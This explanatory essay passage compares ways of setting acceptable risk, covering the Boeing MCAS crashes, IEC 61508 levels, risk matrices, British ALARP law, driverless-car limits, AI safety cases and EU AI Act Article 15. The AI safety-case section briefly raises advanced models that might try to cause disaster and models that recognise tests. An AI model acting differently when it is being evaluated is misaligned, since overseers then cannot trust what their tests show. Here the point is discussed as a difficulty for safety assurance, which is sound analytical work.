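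### How Boeing misjudged MCAS

All these rules depend on putting each failure in the right class. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

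On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157.

Boeing had classed unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Boeing's pilots had tried this in a simulator, where engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the broken sensor. In the real flights, the broken sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous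 flight, a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

The class also determined how closely Boeing had to examine the system. According to the Indonesian investigators' report, which AirInsight quotes, a "major" failure did not require two of the more rigorous analyses. One traces the effects of each part's failure, and the other traces an accident back to its possible causes. Either could have drawn attention to the single sensor. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the limit on its probability would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the single-failure rule would have forbidden relying on one sensor.

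The accident had other causes. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. But a safe design should have tolerated one bad sensor.

Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA (2020) also required that safety no longer depend on how quickly pilots carry out an emergency procedure. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

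### Safety integrity levels

For a plant's protective equipment, the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 come closer to using a plain success rate. The bands are:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangers it must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | At least 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | At least 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | At least 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | At least 99.99% |

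The hazard determines which level a plant needs. Suppose dangerous pressure occurs once in ten years, and the company wants an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which puts it in level 3. A 99% success rate would be far too low for this hazard, though it would be enough for one that could only spoil a batch of paint.

In the earlier example of two-out-of-three voting, the level depends on whether the three sensors fail independently. If they do, the system misses one danger in 2,500 and meets the target. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, it misses about one in 770 and drops to level 2. The standard therefore requires more than a calculated probability. It restricts how engineers may arrange the parts, and it requires careful development to prevent design mistakes, which the formulas don't cover.

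### Risk matrices

A large refinery may have hundreds of hazards, too many to analyse in such detail. Companies often sort them with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each square has a colour or a score that shows how urgently the company should act.

MIRI's reliability engineer gives invented probabilities for some typical hazards, such as a 1 in 10 chance each year that a valve scalds a worker with steam, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a toxic gas leak poisons an operator. Well-run American oil companies would tolerate a risk rated orange only while they arranged to reduce it, and might shut the plant over one rated red. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, about the same as the average American's risk of dying in a car crash.

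Risk matrices can mislead. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. One reason is that each square covers a wide range. If a square spans a factor of ten in both likelihood and severity, two risks in it can differ almost a hundredfold.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose that in a simple matrix, a probability is high above 50% and a loss is high above $500,000. A risk is low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are.

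| | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1 | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| Risk 2 | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

The company would deal with Risk 1 first, although Risk 2 has four times the expected loss. Now suppose that in a set of risks, the probability starts at 75% for a negligible loss and falls by one percentage point for every extra $10,000 of loss. Every "medium" risk then has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. The matrix would always put a medium and a low risk in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get the order right half the time.

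Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where probability falls as severity rises. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such cases are common, because many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones. The pharmacy's two techniques fit the same pattern.

A risk matrix is still quick, and it helps people with little data discuss what might go wrong. It is reasonable for a first sorting if someone then estimates the expected losses from any risks that matter. Wolters Kluwer, a professional information publisher, suggests spending less time on whether a probability deserves a 3 or a 4 and more time on whether the most important safeguards work.

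### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under the courts' interpretation, which goes back to a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This applies even when the risk is already below a set limit.

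Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and has a 1% chance of preventing a death during its working life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £20,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The British rule would probably require it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The rule would not require a guard that cost £1 million, or 50 times the benefit.

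Regulators combine this duty with rough limits. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is generally intolerable. Below about 1 in a million, it seldom asks for further precautions. Between these limits, a company cannot defend a success rate of 99.99% if it could cheaply reach 99.999%.

The company exposes its workers to the machine, and if it doesn't spend the extra £10,000 on the guard, it is unlikely to give the money to a hospital or another cause where, an economist can object, it might save more lives. Estimates of a precaution's benefit are also uncertain, and a company that doesn't want to pay has a reason to choose a low one. Requiring the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the benefit makes it harder for the company to use a low estimate to justify leaving out the guard.

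### Benefit and risk in medicine

Medicines regulators will accept a drug that seriously harms some patients if it benefits the intended patients enough. Clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, causes a severe loss of infection-fighting white blood cells in slightly under 1% of the people who take it. Several countries withdrew or restricted it after patients in Finland died in 1975. In 1989 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for severely ill patients whom other drugs had not helped, on condition that they had regular blood tests.

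The tests reveal hidden failures, usually while doctors can still reverse them by stopping the drug. The risk isn't justified for someone who would recover on a safer drug. Another patient might face the same success and failure rates but have no safer drug that would work, and that changes the right decision.

Regulators don't generally insist that a new drug beat the best existing one, because some patients can't tolerate the best one. They do usually want trials that show a benefit, and sick people may die while the trials run. Patients can weigh the risk of a drug and refuse it, whereas pedestrians can't opt out of the risk from driverless cars.

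### A fixed limit or an improvement on the present?

Driverless-car rules in 2026 include both numerical limits on risk and comparisons with human drivers. An EU regulation of 2022 suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government was still bringing into force in 2026, calls for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". US federal rules have not required companies to pass either test in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment standards, and the regulator can seek a recall if a defect appears, as it did with Cruise. Some states also require permits.

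At an average of 25 miles an hour, the EU figure allows one death in 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. By the rule of three, showing that a car meets this limit would take 750 million miles without a death, almost three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The British test is also stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted, so Waymo's comparison with average drivers doesn't show whether its cars would pass.

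The best argument for a comparative test, as with the early air bags, is the harm caused by delay. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region. Driverless cars available now would kill 900 a year, and a better version available in five years would kill 100. If the region can replace all its human drivers at once, allowing the first version saves 500 lives before the better one arrives, but a fixed limit of 200 deaths a year would forbid that first version.

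This assumes that early use doesn't delay the better version. If a shocking crash led to a ban, and the ban delayed the better version by a year, an extra 900 people would die, more than the early cars had saved. Early use could also bring the better version sooner, since experience on the road helps companies improve their cars.

A fixed limit is most useful where current practice is a poor standard. If human drivers became more careless, a comparative test would let driverless cars become more dangerous too. A limit also protects people who gain nothing from a technique and never agreed to it. Comparing averages can hide a small chance of a fleet-wide failure, such as a bad software update that kills thousands in one day.

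A test that compares the technique with the present alternative suits failures that are separate and limited, such as most car crashes, especially where the alternative does a lot of harm. A fixed limit is better for disasters that nobody could correct afterwards, even if the technique does better than the alternative on average.

### The two rules at the pharmacy

The pharmacy could apply either rule to its label software. Suppose its fixed limit is one wrong label in a million reaching a patient, with no limit on failures that only take up staff time. Technique A fails because nobody notices its mistakes. Technique B would pass if the pharmacist always saw its gibberish and wrote the label by hand, but relying on that repeats Boeing's mistake of assuming that a person will always respond correctly. If the pharmacist catches 99.5% of B's failures, one label in 2,000 is still wrong when it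 reaches a patient.

The pharmacy now uses human translators who get 99.8% of labels right. If their mistakes are as silent and costly as A's, at 1,000 units each, the comparison is:

| | Technique A | Technique B | Human translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Wrong labels reaching patients | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Loss over 1,000 labels | 10,000 | 1,495 | 2,000 |
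| At most one wrong label in a million? | No | No | No |
| Less loss than the translators? | No | Yes | – |

Both rules lead to the same decision about A, but they lead to different decisions about B. The fixed limit would allow the pharmacist to miss only one in 100,000 of B's failures, which is probably beyond any human checker, while the comparative rule requires catching only about 99%. The translators don't meet the fixed limit either. If the pharmacy applies that limit only to new techniques, it will reject B and keep a method that lets four times as many wrong labels reach patients.

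The rules also disagree about A in a town without translators. Suppose patients there get labels in a language they can't read, and 5% of them take the medicine wrongly, at a loss of 1,000 units each. That is 50,000 units per 1,000 labels, five times the loss with A. B would be better still, but if only A is for sale, the fixed limit would forbid it, even though the software would keep 40 patients in every 1,000 from taking their medicine wrongly. The comparative rule would allow it.

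The British duty would add a requirement in either place. If a list of approved phrases would cheaply prevent most of the remaining mistakes, the pharmacy would have to use it, even if its software already performed better than the alternative.

### Safety cases for AI

Many AI systems can do too many things for anyone to list their failures in a table. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people.

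A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The pharmacy might claim that Technique B is safe enough for ordinary prescriptions in Spanish. It would then have to show how often B fails on these labels, that the pharmacist catches at least 99% of the failures, and that staff send all other prescriptions to a translator. The success rate is evidence for only the first of these. If the pharmacy has never measured the catch rate, the safety case makes it easy to see that the 99% figure is unsupported.

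Developers of an advanced AI model might argue that it cannot cause a particular disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable. The other two depend on evidence that is difficult to obtain about attackers, shared weaknesses and models that recognise tests. Anthropic's risk report has a similar form.

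MIRI's engineer writes that a mature industry facing a risk as large as human extinction would halt its operations while experts drafted and revised safety cases. Engineers normally report the residual risk, meaning what remains after all the precautions, but the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its own. A company can't show that its residual risk is acceptable without at least a rough estimate, though for now any number would be mostly guesswork.

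Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that its safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A safety case therefore needs an independent reviewer who has the power to reject it and a reason to look for what it leaves out.

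### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. Its high-risk class includes systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as some AI in regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum.

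High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the article, developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so fail-safe design is an option but is not required in every case. Developers must separately protect the systems against attackers, including those who tamper with training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes.

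The EU postponed these duties a few days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The AI Act will not apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission can instead add AI requirements under the existing machinery law, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

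The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what "appropriate" means in practice. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that once the EU officially publishes the standards, a developer who follows them will be presumed to comply with the duties they cover. Much therefore depends on whether the standards require only an accuracy figure or also evidence of how a system fails and who would notice.
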